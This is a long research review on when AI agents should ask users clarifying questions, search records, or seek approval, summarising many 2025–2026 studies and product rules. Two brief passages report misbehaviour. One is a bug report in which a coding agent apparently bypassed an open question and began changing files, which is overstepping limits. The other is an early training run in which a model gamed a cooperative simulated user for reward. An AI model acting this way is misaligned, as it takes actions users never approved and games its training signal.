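| CLARITI | The complete version of each issue | One safe question can outscore a thorough set |

The third of these loopholes appeared in practice. In early experiments for the ICML paper, the model learned to ask whether the user had any more information. The cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its goal, so the model kept asking. The researchers closed the loophole by switching to a stricter simulated user, which answers such questions with "No, that's all." But a real customer might answer the same question by mentioning the gift card, so a model trained with the strict user may avoid an open question that would have replaced several narrow ones.

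Li and colleagues guard against leaks by forbidding their simulated user to state any figures. They also found that a poor simulated user can make the reward unreliable. With a 3-billion-parameter model playing the user, the trained agent asked about 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when GPT-4o played it. In a check of eight conversations, the small model's reply matched the user's real intention only once. Asked which expense it meant, for example, it named research and development when the right answer was administrative costs. The agent would have received little or no reward for asking a good question. *When and What to Ask* (2026) relies even more heavily on one model, which both plays the user and scores the conversation, so a misunderstanding could affect both the reply and the reward.

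HiL-Bench, CIGAsk, CLARITI, the ICML paper and *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* did not test their trained models with real users. Wu and colleagues did, as did M R and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues expect their gains to be an upper bound, because real people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to elaborate. Their simulated users also have fixed preferences from the start, but a person shopping for a laptop may discover what they want only while answering the questions.

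## Finding the answer without asking the user

Even a well-chosen question wastes the user's time if the agent could have found the answer in a file. Whether an agent should look before it asks depends on what kind of information it lacks.

### Facts, preferences and decisions

An agent should normally look up facts, such as who started a job or what a function returns, because the records are often more accurate than the user's memory. It can infer preferences from past conversations and earlier work, though it may get them wrong. It can't look up a decision the user hasn't made or permission the user hasn't given. If the user gave permission earlier, the agent can look that up, but it must also check that the permission covers the present action.

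In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 events from simulated shop and airline conversations by where the agent could find the information it was missing. The agent needed something from the company's records or rules in 89.1% of the events, and something from the customer in 10.9%. Customer service has unusually complete records, so an agent helping someone choose a present would probably need information from the user more often.

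### Looking around shows what to ask

An agent often can't tell what to ask until it has investigated. One HiL-Bench database has seven similarly labelled rating columns, and it's unclear from the request which one holds the "overall" rating. The agent has no reason to ask about this until it opens the database, and then it can name the columns and let the user choose.

Elfeki and colleagues measured this effect on HiL-Bench's database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it could only read the request and ask questions. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself. HiL-Bench's gaps are meant to emerge during the work, so inspection would matter less for requests that are obviously incomplete.

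Agents can also ask fewer questions if they first look for the answers themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 500 real software issues from which GPT-4o had removed much of the detail. A simulated user had the full issue and a list of the files that needed changing. An agent could find those files by searching the code, but it often needed the user to explain how the software should behave.

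When the instructions required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Both Claude Sonnet models in the study explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 asked four questions per issue on average, while Qwen 3 Coder, which asked immediately, needed six to get about the same amount of new information. Qwen also sometimes asked where the files were and then searched for them anyway. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that exploring first reduced the number of questions.

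The researchers also made questions optional and gave each model a mixture of complete and shortened issues. Under neutral instructions, Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened issues. When it was told that questions were critical to success, this fell to 18%, and it asked about only 3% of the complete issues. Qwen never asked under any instructions. These models are now old, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that spent longer reading the code before asking would have been scored as if it hadn't noticed the missing information.

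### A second agent to spot the gaps

An agent that is exploring and editing code may not stop to consider what it doesn't know. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave that job to a second agent, which reads the record of the first agent's work and checks for missing information. On software issues with details removed, the pair solved 69.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

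*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised paper, reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of the issues when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4% when it had complete instructions. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the loss from incomplete instructions. It asked about 69% of the issues, averaging three questions on each. On the other 31%, it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask.

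These figures imply that the agent without questions solved only about 44% of the issues the pair chose to ask about. The pair solved 66% of them, so it was good at identifying where it needed help. With Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% overall, but it asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged nearly nine questions per task.

Part of the advantage over a single agent may come from the second agent's extra computation. *CONTRA* (2026) also reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. CONTRA's own method gathers a wide range of possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. It scored higher than theirs with each of four models, on a measure that rewards both finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones.

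### Settling the goal before looking

An agent that doesn't know what the user wants may look up the wrong things. If a customer asks for a "later" flight, the records can list every later departure but not how much later the customer has in mind. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a system, PROUR, that settles the customer's goal before it checks anything else:

1. A model proposes five interpretations of what the customer wants.
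2. For each interpretation k, it estimates the probability pₖ of each possible next action. It also averages these estimates to get p̄.
3. It calculates how much the interpretations disagree, D = H(p̄) − average H(pₖ), and how much doubt remains within them, U = average H(pₖ). H is entropy, which is zero when one action is certain.
4. If D is above 0.25, the agent asks the customer. If D is lower but U is above 0.20, it checks the records and rules. Otherwise it acts.

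Suppose the agent would be certain to cancel eval-2 under half the interpretations of "cancel my job" and certain to cancel eval-3 under the other half. Then D is 0.69 and U is zero, so the agent asks the user. If the agent would be evenly split between cancelling eval-2 and eval-3 under every interpretation, D is zero and U is 0.69, so it looks for the answer without asking.

The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the main agent. In every version, the agent could still talk to customers and use its tools as usual.

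| Added step | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 18.0% | 28.9 |
| Asking only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 23.2 |
| Checking only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 30.7 |
| Asking or checking | 27.0% | 29.3% | 21.3 |

Checking alone didn't help on shop tasks, even though the customer doesn't have most of the information missing from such conversations. The small share the customer does have evidently matters a lot. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the differences between the last three versions on those tasks are negligible.

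Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their order with the reverse. In the cluster incident, PROUR might ask which job the user meant when a list of jobs would have shown that the user owned only one. An agent could avoid this by starting with quick look-ups that would be useful whatever the user meant, then asking about the goal before any longer search.

### Inferring preferences from past sessions

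A request to "normalize" data could mean rescaling the values from 0 to 1, or converting them to z-scores, which measure how far each value is from the average. A colleague might know which one the user usually means. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn such habits from five earlier sessions with the same simulated user.

With the history, the share of requests that models solved in their first reply, without asking a question, rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points across twelve models. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 24% to 60%. The share solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points on average, so the history mainly helped models reach the right program sooner.

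Some of the benefit of past sessions didn't come from knowing the user. GPT-5.5 solved 2% of requests in its first reply when it had no history, 31% when it had the user's own history, and 29% when it had other users' sessions. Perhaps seeing anyone's finished sessions led it to attempt the code immediately. The user's own history mattered more for GLM-5.2, which solved 47% with it and 35% with other users' sessions.

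Xu and colleagues got better results when another model first checked whether the past sessions contained enough evidence. If they did, that model pointed the assistant to the most useful session. If not, it listed what was still unclear. With this check, GPT-5.5 solved 44% of requests in its first reply. But the simulated users always kept the same habits, whereas a real person may want z-scores in one project and a 0-to-1 scale in the next.

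When there is no history to consult, the agent can still consider whether the user is likely to care which option it chooses. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tells the agent to consider whether a real user would "genuinely be satisfied with ANY valid option". If so, the agent can choose one itself, but it should ask if the user probably has a particular option in mind.

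### When to trust a memory

A remembered fact may be out of date, and a remembered preference may have applied only once. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, a preprint from August, introduced a test of these cases called the Memory-Clarification Boundary. Each item gives a model something from an earlier conversation and a new situation, and the model chooses among four actions:

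- **Save it as a lasting memory**, as with "I always prefer dark mode".
- **Limit it to one occasion**, as with "Use APA for this report" when the next report is unrelated.
- **Check a source**, as with a restaurant's opening hours a month later.
- **Ask the user**, as with "Make it like last time" when several earlier documents fit.

Four models each responded to 70 items twice, once by naming the action they would take and once by selecting a tool. The two choices matched on 57% of items for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Gemma4-E4B and 23% for Qwen3.5-9B. Sonnet was right 81% of the time when it named an action and 53% when it selected a tool. When Gemma selected tools, it saved a lasting memory 41 times, checked a source once and never asked the user, although 18 items called for a check and 12 for a question.

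The two prompts also differed in wording and in the role they gave the model, so the switch to tools may not have caused the mismatch. Developers should still test which tool an agent selects, because it may differ from the agent's stated choice. Clear rules may also help, since Haiku's accuracy at naming actions rose from 63% to 86% when the prompt included five rules about when to save, check or ask.

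Under all three prompts, when the models named actions, they recognised the need for a check more often than the need for a question, but most of these differences could have been due to chance. The test doesn't carry out the chosen actions, so it can't measure how much harm a wrong choice would do.

### What looking costs

Searching takes time and computing power. When Claude Sonnet 4 had nobody to ask in the Ambig-SWE experiments, it explored the code so extensively that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran that condition on only 100 of the 500 issues to limit the expense. Its average number of steps still rose from 65 to 75 when it could ask. A user will often prefer a slower agent to an interruption, but not if a five-second answer would save an hour's search.

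Searching can also expose private information. An agent that looks through someone's email to find their usual hotel may open messages about their health or finances, when it could have asked for the hotel's name. Li, Yao and Zheng warn that a check may send sensitive details to an outside service. An agent should search only the records the task requires and get permission before opening others.

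Finally, a search can make an agent confident in a wrong answer. In HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues found that confusing databases led agents to settle on the wrong table, column or definition, and that large codebases led them to plausible but incorrect solutions.

Agents don't reliably take more care when a mistake would be worse. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running software systems. It varied how clearly the request identified the target and how much damage an action could do. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and signs of greater potential damage only weakly affected their behaviour.

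### One coding request, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "Normalize the age column and update the customer table." A careful agent could proceed as follows:

1. **List what the request leaves open.** The agent needs to know where the column is, which kind of normalization the user wants, and whether "update" allows it to overwrite the live table.
2. **Look up the facts.** It finds the table, the code that reads it and the existing tests, without changing anything. It stops searching when new results no longer rule out any possibility.
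3. **Look for evidence of the preference.** It finds that the project's other columns use z-scores, but that a report reading the age column expects values from 0 to 1. In an earlier session the user chose z-scores, but for a different project.
4. **Check whether the remaining doubt matters.** The two methods would produce different values, and the wrong one could break the report, so the agent shouldn't guess.
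5. **Ask one question that includes the findings.** It could write, "The other columns use z-scores, but the sales report expects ages from 0 to 1. Which should I use?"
6. **Do the work on a copy.** The agent makes the change, runs the tests and saves a backup of the original table.
7. **Get permission if the user hasn't already given it.** If "update" might have meant only the code, the agent shows the user the result and asks before overwriting the live table.

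If every use of the column had required z-scores, the agent could have skipped the question in step 5 and stated its assumption. It would still have needed permission to overwrite the table.

### How to test whether looking first is better

None of these experiments isolates the effect of looking before asking. To do that, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks twice, telling it to look first in one run and ask first in the other. The agent could both look and ask in each run, with the same limits on steps and questions. The files would contain the answers to some tasks, and only the user would know others. In a third group of tasks, the files would contain a plausible but wrong answer. The users should be real people, because answering questions doesn't take up a simulated user's time.

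Searching before asking would be better if it produced at least as many correct results with fewer questions, while staying within preset limits on waiting time and access to private records. It would be worse if the agent asked fewer questions because it trusted the misleading files. The better approach may also differ between facts and preferences, in which case the agent would need to work out which kind of information it lacks before deciding whether to search or ask first.

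## Asking at the start or during the work

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* argues for early questions with the example of an agent asked for a quarterly report. The agent spends 30 actions building a table by calendar quarter before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters. One question at the second step would have saved that work.

The argument for asking later is that an agent often doesn't know what to ask until it has started the work, as on HiL-Bench's database tasks. Here, it may open the accounts and find that the company changed its fiscal year halfway through the period, which the user had forgotten.

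Both arguments can be right, because an answer may be most useful at a time when the agent can't yet ask the question.

### Supplying the answer at different times

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, which researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers published in May 2026, measures how the usefulness of an answer changes as work proceeds. The researchers used 84 tasks from Pu and colleagues' LHAW collection, all with missing details. They removed the agents' tool for asking questions and supplied the details themselves, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

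The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the average number of actions the same model took with complete instructions. In two other conditions, the agent either had the detail from the start or never received it. With three tries per condition and three or four models per task, there were 6,048 runs.

The researchers expected an answer to lose value as more of the agent's actions came to depend on the missing detail. They express this as a bound:

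VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

VOI(0) is how much the answer would help at the start, VOI(t) is how much it would help at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions that depend on the missing detail. Suppose knowing the file format from the start would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points. Once a quarter of the actions depend on a guess about the format, the answer can add at most 30 points. The researchers predicted that C would rise quickly when the goal is missing, since nearly every action depends on it. They expected a slower rise when an input is missing, such as the location of a dataset, because only some steps need it and the agent may find it by searching.

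The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, which is true of a sent email but not of a draft program. The paper also defines C as a share of the actions taken so far, so the bound implies that an agent whose first action depended on the goal would gain nothing from learning the goal immediately afterwards. C should instead be a share of all the actions in the task. The researchers didn't measure C, so the bound explains why they expected a decline but doesn't predict how large it should be.

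The table shows pass@3 (success in at least one of three tries). A case is one task attempted by one model.

| Missing detail | Cases | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas (tool use)** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
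| **SWE-Bench Pro (programming)** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| **TheAgentCompany (office work)** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

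The benefit of clarification fell most sharply on MCP-Atlas when the goal was missing. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through worked almost as well as including it in the request, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet and the models chose the wrong format. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished.

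The researchers conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. The evidence from MCP-Atlas is weak, because supplying the information at 30% or 50% beat never supplying it by only three points, or about one case in 28. The programming tasks support the conclusion better.

The results also contradict the warning in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse for the agent than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information helped regardless of what kind of information was missing, probably because an agent can rewrite code. On MCP-Atlas, agents did worse with late information about inputs than with none, but the difference at the 90% point was only about two cases.

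Many of the other differences are also small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 on MCP-Atlas is from 14 cases to nine, and several of those cases are the same task attempted by different models. Only five cases on that benchmark tested missing context. Agents failed most of the office tasks even with full information, so timing could make little difference there. In a stricter statistical test, the only reliable gains came from supplying goals or constraints within the first 30% of the work, on tasks that agents always failed without them.

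Delay also wasted work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with complete instructions rose from zero at 10% to 22% at 90%. On the programming tasks, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, because an agent may learn something useful from a step that a fully informed agent would have skipped, such as listing the tables in a database to find the right one.

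The experiment is good evidence that agents should settle the goal very early. It can't show that they should ask all their questions early, because the researchers supplied the right detail whether or not the agent could have known it was missing.

### When models chose to ask

The researchers also ran 300 sessions on the office tasks in which the models could ask a simulated user for the missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked at 50%. GPT-5.2 sometimes asked several questions, while Claude never asked more than one. Newer models have superseded all three.

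The prompt in these sessions warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool, so they might have asked even less often in ordinary use.

The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time. The models did ask late by the standard of the MCP-Atlas results, but these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal early made no measurable difference. Claude solved 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 3%, although Claude asked later and less often. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking late is better, but timing wasn't the main factor in their success.

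### Questions at each stage of a research report

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let agents ask questions at different stages while researching and writing long reports. An agent could consult a simulated user once while planning, up to three times during the research, and once before writing, with one or two questions each time. The table shows how closely reports by two older models on 30 tasks matched a reference report, on a scale of 0 to 100.

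| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During the research | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking the user questions with both models, even though the agents could ask more often during the research. Asking only at the planning stage gave Llama about nine-tenths of the benefit of asking at every stage, but gave Gemini less than half. Some of Gemini's additional gain from asking at every stage may have come from having more chances to ask, since an agent could then ask up to five times.

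The simulated user answered from the reference report, so its replies could specify from the start what the finished report should cover. A real person may decide this only after seeing some findings, which would make later questions more valuable than they were in this test.

### Interrupting people

The best time for an agent to ask may be a bad time for the user, who is usually doing something else. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether the timing of an interruption matters to the person interrupted. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 students corrected documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications, while a news alert with a question occasionally filled the screen.

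When the alert came in the middle of a step, the students reported 56% more annoyance and 49% more frustration than when it came between steps. They also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it waited for a break. The timing had no detectable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly the students returned to them, although the software recorded times only to the nearest second.

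Interruptions can make work more stressful even when people work faster. In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people played a personnel manager answering emails. In some rounds, a "supervisor" contacted them with a question about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the questions, they finished the emails in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when not. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote shorter messages and reported more stress, frustration and effort. A developer who measured only the time users lost to an agent's questions would miss these effects.

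People worked equally fast whether the supervisor's questions concerned personnel matters or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a question is harmless just because it concerns the user's current project. Mark and colleagues didn't vary when the interruptions came, so their results don't show when an agent should ask.

Both experiments are old and neither involved AI agents, but they suggest that an agent should hold a question for a few minutes if the user is about to finish something. Few agents can tell when a user is about to finish. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, under which a question that can wait stays with the task until the user next looks at it.

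### Agreeing a plan first

Several coding agents now have a mode in which the agent explores the project, asks questions and proposes a plan before it changes anything. Google added one to its Gemini CLI agent in March 2026. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a mode in which the agent can search and read the code but can't modify the project's files. The agent asks about the user's goals, then proposes a strategy for the user to review. Anthropic says that clarifying questions are especially common in Claude's version of this mode.

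This approach gets some of the benefits of both early and late questions. The agent learns about the task by reading files, without committing to a guess. In the bound, C stays close to zero while the agent explores, so the answers lose little of their value. In the quarterly report example, the agent could open the accounts, notice the change of fiscal year and ask about it before building any tables.

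The evidence for planning first is indirect. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, questions at the planning stage helped most, but the agents asked them before doing any research. A fair test would compare an agent that explores and proposes a plan with one that starts work immediately and can ask at any time. Like any request for approval, a plan helps only if users read it.

Even a good plan can't anticipate everything, so *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) adds reviews to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at three points. The first looks for important choices that neither the plan nor the request has settled, the second checks whether a later change to the plan needs the user's approval, and the third checks whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions. On five research tasks, Codex disclosed the key problems only when it used these reviews. The researchers adapted the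 tasks from known failures, so the results show that the reviews can catch such problems but not how often they would raise needless concerns.

### Working while the user is away

An agent can often keep working while it waits for an answer. In the quarterly report example, it could collect the invoices while it waits to hear how to group them. This reduces the delay from asking, which strengthens the case for asking as soon as a gap appears.

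*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, an agent needs a missing fact and may also have work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, it can either search the records for the fact or do some of the other work, and it can also send the user a question. The user is only sometimes available. If the agent finds the fact before the user replies, it withdraws the question.

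Having other work to do can make it better to ask sooner. Suppose an agent is buying supplies and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders have a 50% chance of containing it, and the manager has a 50% chance of being available in any period. With the values Wang and colleagues use for delay, searching and interruptions, an agent with nothing else to do should search first. But an agent that still has to calculate the suppliers' prices should ask immediately, because the manager can answer while it calculates, whereas searching would delay the calculation. The chance that the manager has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often may therefore be making better use of everyone's time.

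The best choice is harder to find when several agents share one user. The user should normally answer an urgent question first, but if the agent asking it could probably find the answer in the records, it may be better to answer a less urgent question that nobody else can. In one of the paper's examples, adding a third agent reverses which of the other two the user should answer first.

The researchers tested a method for coordinating such questions with GPT-6.1 Sol, which carried out groups of four purchasing tasks. When the user was available a quarter of the time and the penalty for searching was low, the method reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and questions by 27% on average, compared with always asking. When the user was always available and the penalty for searching was high, the agents asked every question, so the method gave no reduction. Each setting had only ten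 groups of tasks, and a script simulated the user. The agents also never acted on a guess, so the study doesn't cover the choice between asking and making an assumption.

Coordination matters mainly to people who run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that few Codex users outside OpenAI did this in June, although it was common among OpenAI staff.

Some work has to stop until the user replies. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, gives the example of an agent that may keep retrieving old records while a confirmation request is pending, but must wait before taking any action that needs the user's consent. Products don't always wait. In a bug report titled *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, a user of the Cursor code editor describes leaving a question open to take a phone call. About ten minutes later, the agent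 had apparently chosen its recommended option and begun changing files.

If a user may take a long time to answer a question, Anthropic lets developers save the session, shut the program down, and resume when the user replies. Users can also correct an agent without waiting for a question. In Replit, a service for building software with an agent, follow-up messages by default reach the agent while it is working, much like the messages in the timing experiment.

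### Asking several questions at once

An agent that has several questions can send them together and interrupt the user only once. For example, the question tool from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, can include several questions in one request and let the user skip some.

But an agent that waits to collect questions may have to guess in the meantime. Suppose questions come up 5, 20 and 50 minutes into an hour's work. If the agent asks all three at minute 50, it will have spent 45 minutes building on its guess about the first. That may be harmless if the question was about the colour of a chart, but if it was about the purpose of the report, most of the work may be wrong. Collecting questions also works badly when one answer determines what to ask next.

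A sensible compromise is for the agent to explore first and then send all its questions together. Later, it can save up minor questions and interrupt the user only when much of the remaining work depends on the answer. This follows from the evidence on early goals and on interruptions, but none of these experiments compared grouped questions with separate ones. Wang and colleagues let their user answer only one question per period. They leave to future work the more realistic case of a person who checks in, answers several questions and stays available for a while. In that case, they expect that an agent should have its questions ready before the person arrives.

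### Tasks that last hours or days

The longest tasks in the timing experiment took about 121 actions, and the sharpest result came from tasks of at most 20 actions. It is unclear how to apply that result to an agent that works for three days. The agent could explore for about seven hours before asking if the goal has to be clear within the first 10% of the work, but only for a few minutes if it has to be clear after the first action or two.

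Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment on tasks of very different lengths. They would supply the missing detail after 5, 50 or 500 actions, as well as at fixed percentages of the task, and record how many earlier actions depended on it. If the value of an answer fell as the number of dependent actions rose, regardless of task length, an agent could safely explore for hours as long as none of its actions relied on a guess about the missing detail.

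That would show when answers are useful, but a trial with real users would have to show when to ask for them. The users would bring their own work, and the researchers would randomly assign each task to one of four schedules:

- the agent asks everything before it starts;
- it explores without changing anything, then presents a plan and its questions together;
- it asks each question when it comes up and continues with other work;
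- it saves its questions for agreed times, such as the start and end of the day.

Every group should use the same agent and allow it the same number of questions. The researchers would compare the quality of the finished work, how much work the agent had to redo, how long the task took, and how much time the questions took and stress they caused. They would also need to record whether each gap was visible in the original request. Asking everything at the start would be enough if most of the serious mistakes came from visible gaps, but it could not prevent mistakes that came from gaps that appeared on the second day.

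A trial lasting several days could also measure how often users change their minds. Someone who asks for a report on Monday may need a different one by Wednesday, even if they answered every question correctly at the start.

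## When agent products ask

Companies that sell agents have already had to decide, without waiting for such trials, when their products stop to ask the user. Their documentation sets out the rules, and usage data and reported incidents partly show what the products actually do.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for comparing products. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without the user, and treats this as separate from capability. A highly capable agent that must consult the user before every action has little autonomy. The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

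| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work. The user can edit the agent's plan or take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work, but asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. |
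| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices and comes back only for things like a password or approval of a consequential step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report. The user can watch it work or shut it down, but nothing else. |

A level 3 agent mostly asks clarifying questions, and a level 4 agent mostly asks for confirmation. For example, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while a level 4 agent would choose a bullet-point format and ask the user to confirm it.

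The scale describes the user's role but doesn't specify how often an agent should ask. An agent that asks for confirmation before sending every email and one that asks only before making large payments could both be at level 4. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

### What 30 products documented in 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to describe 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It records 45 facts about each product. For approval, it notes which actions needed the user's explicit consent, whether one approval covered later actions, and whether the user could withdraw it.

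They took this information from documentation, websites and demos, and didn't test how the agents behaved. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

**Chat products** (12 of the 30) mostly operated at levels 1 to 3. In ordinary conversation, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carried out one set of actions and then waited for the user's next message. ChatGPT's agent mode, however, ranged from level 2 to level 4 and required approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Three command-line agents asked before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands.

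**Browser agents** (5) worked at levels 4 and 5. Their approval rules covered only high-risk steps, such as logging in and paying. Two products, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved once a task had started.

**Enterprise agents** (13) typically operated at level 1 or 2 during setup, while an employee chose the triggers, actions and limits by hand. Once set up, they often ran at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrived or a database changed. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, required approval of actions by default, but agents that started automatically could run without it. In such products, the person who decides when the agent should ask may not be present when it acts.

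Few companies had published evidence that their controls worked. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The Index is also becoming outdated. Its entry for Claude Code lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder as actions that require permission. But since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions.

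### Decodo's comparison of browser agents

A newer comparison comes from Decodo, which sells proxy servers and web-scraping tools and so has a commercial interest in automated browsing. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how the company ranked 45 agents in August. Decodo gave each agent up to two points for each of ten functions, including confirmation before irreversible actions. Its researchers first scored how clearly the agent's maker had documented each function, then tested selected claims on real tasks.

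Ten of the agents had a documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. Seventeen could work while the user was away, and seven of those had no documented confirmation step. Only Amazon's Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop were documented both to complete purchases successfully and to pause before the final commitment.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. Of the 35 agents with documented multi-step tasks, 51% had no documented confirmation step, which leaves about 17 that did, not ten. Decodo may have counted partial documentation in one figure and only full documentation in the other.

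An agent may ask for confirmation without a documented step for it, or skip a step that is documented. Lagonsin reports no test results on whether agents paused when they were supposed to. The overall ranking also helps little, because nine of the ten functions concern other things, such as filling in forms and keeping track of several tabs. Claude for Chrome and Nova Act tied for first with 18 out of 20 points.

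### The rules companies state

The next table lists rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have stated for their own products. The Claude entries come from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, except the one for buying, which comes from Decodo's reading of the Claude for Chrome documentation.

ChatGPT agent works through websites and files on request. Its rules date from its launch in July 2025 and come from OpenAI statements reported by AARP (an American organisation for older people), PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*, and News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. Dots are OpenAI's always-on assistants, described in its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

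Muse is Meta's personal agent. Its rules are described in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) and in company statements in Gear Live (2026) and GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

| Product | Buying | Sending messages | Deleting | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (August 2026) | User approves, in Claude for Chrome | Second AI model reviews | Second model blocks irreversible deletions the user hasn't authorised; user must approve deletion of certain critical folders | Second model reviews most commands |
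| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | User approves; agent refuses bank transfers | User approves emails and must actively supervise | User approves anything destructive or irreversible | — |
| Dots (September 2026) | Depends on what the user has allowed | Depends on what the user has allowed | Depends on what the user has allowed | Depends on what the user has allowed |
| Muse (September to November 2026) | User approves each purchase separately | User approves emails | — | Runs on an isolated machine; a separate program checks all contact with the outside world |

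A dash means that these statements don't cover the action; the product may still ask before taking it. The rules for ChatGPT agent are the oldest and the most likely to have changed. The table omits OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Google's Gemini, but users can check their current defaults in OpenAI's and Google's documentation.

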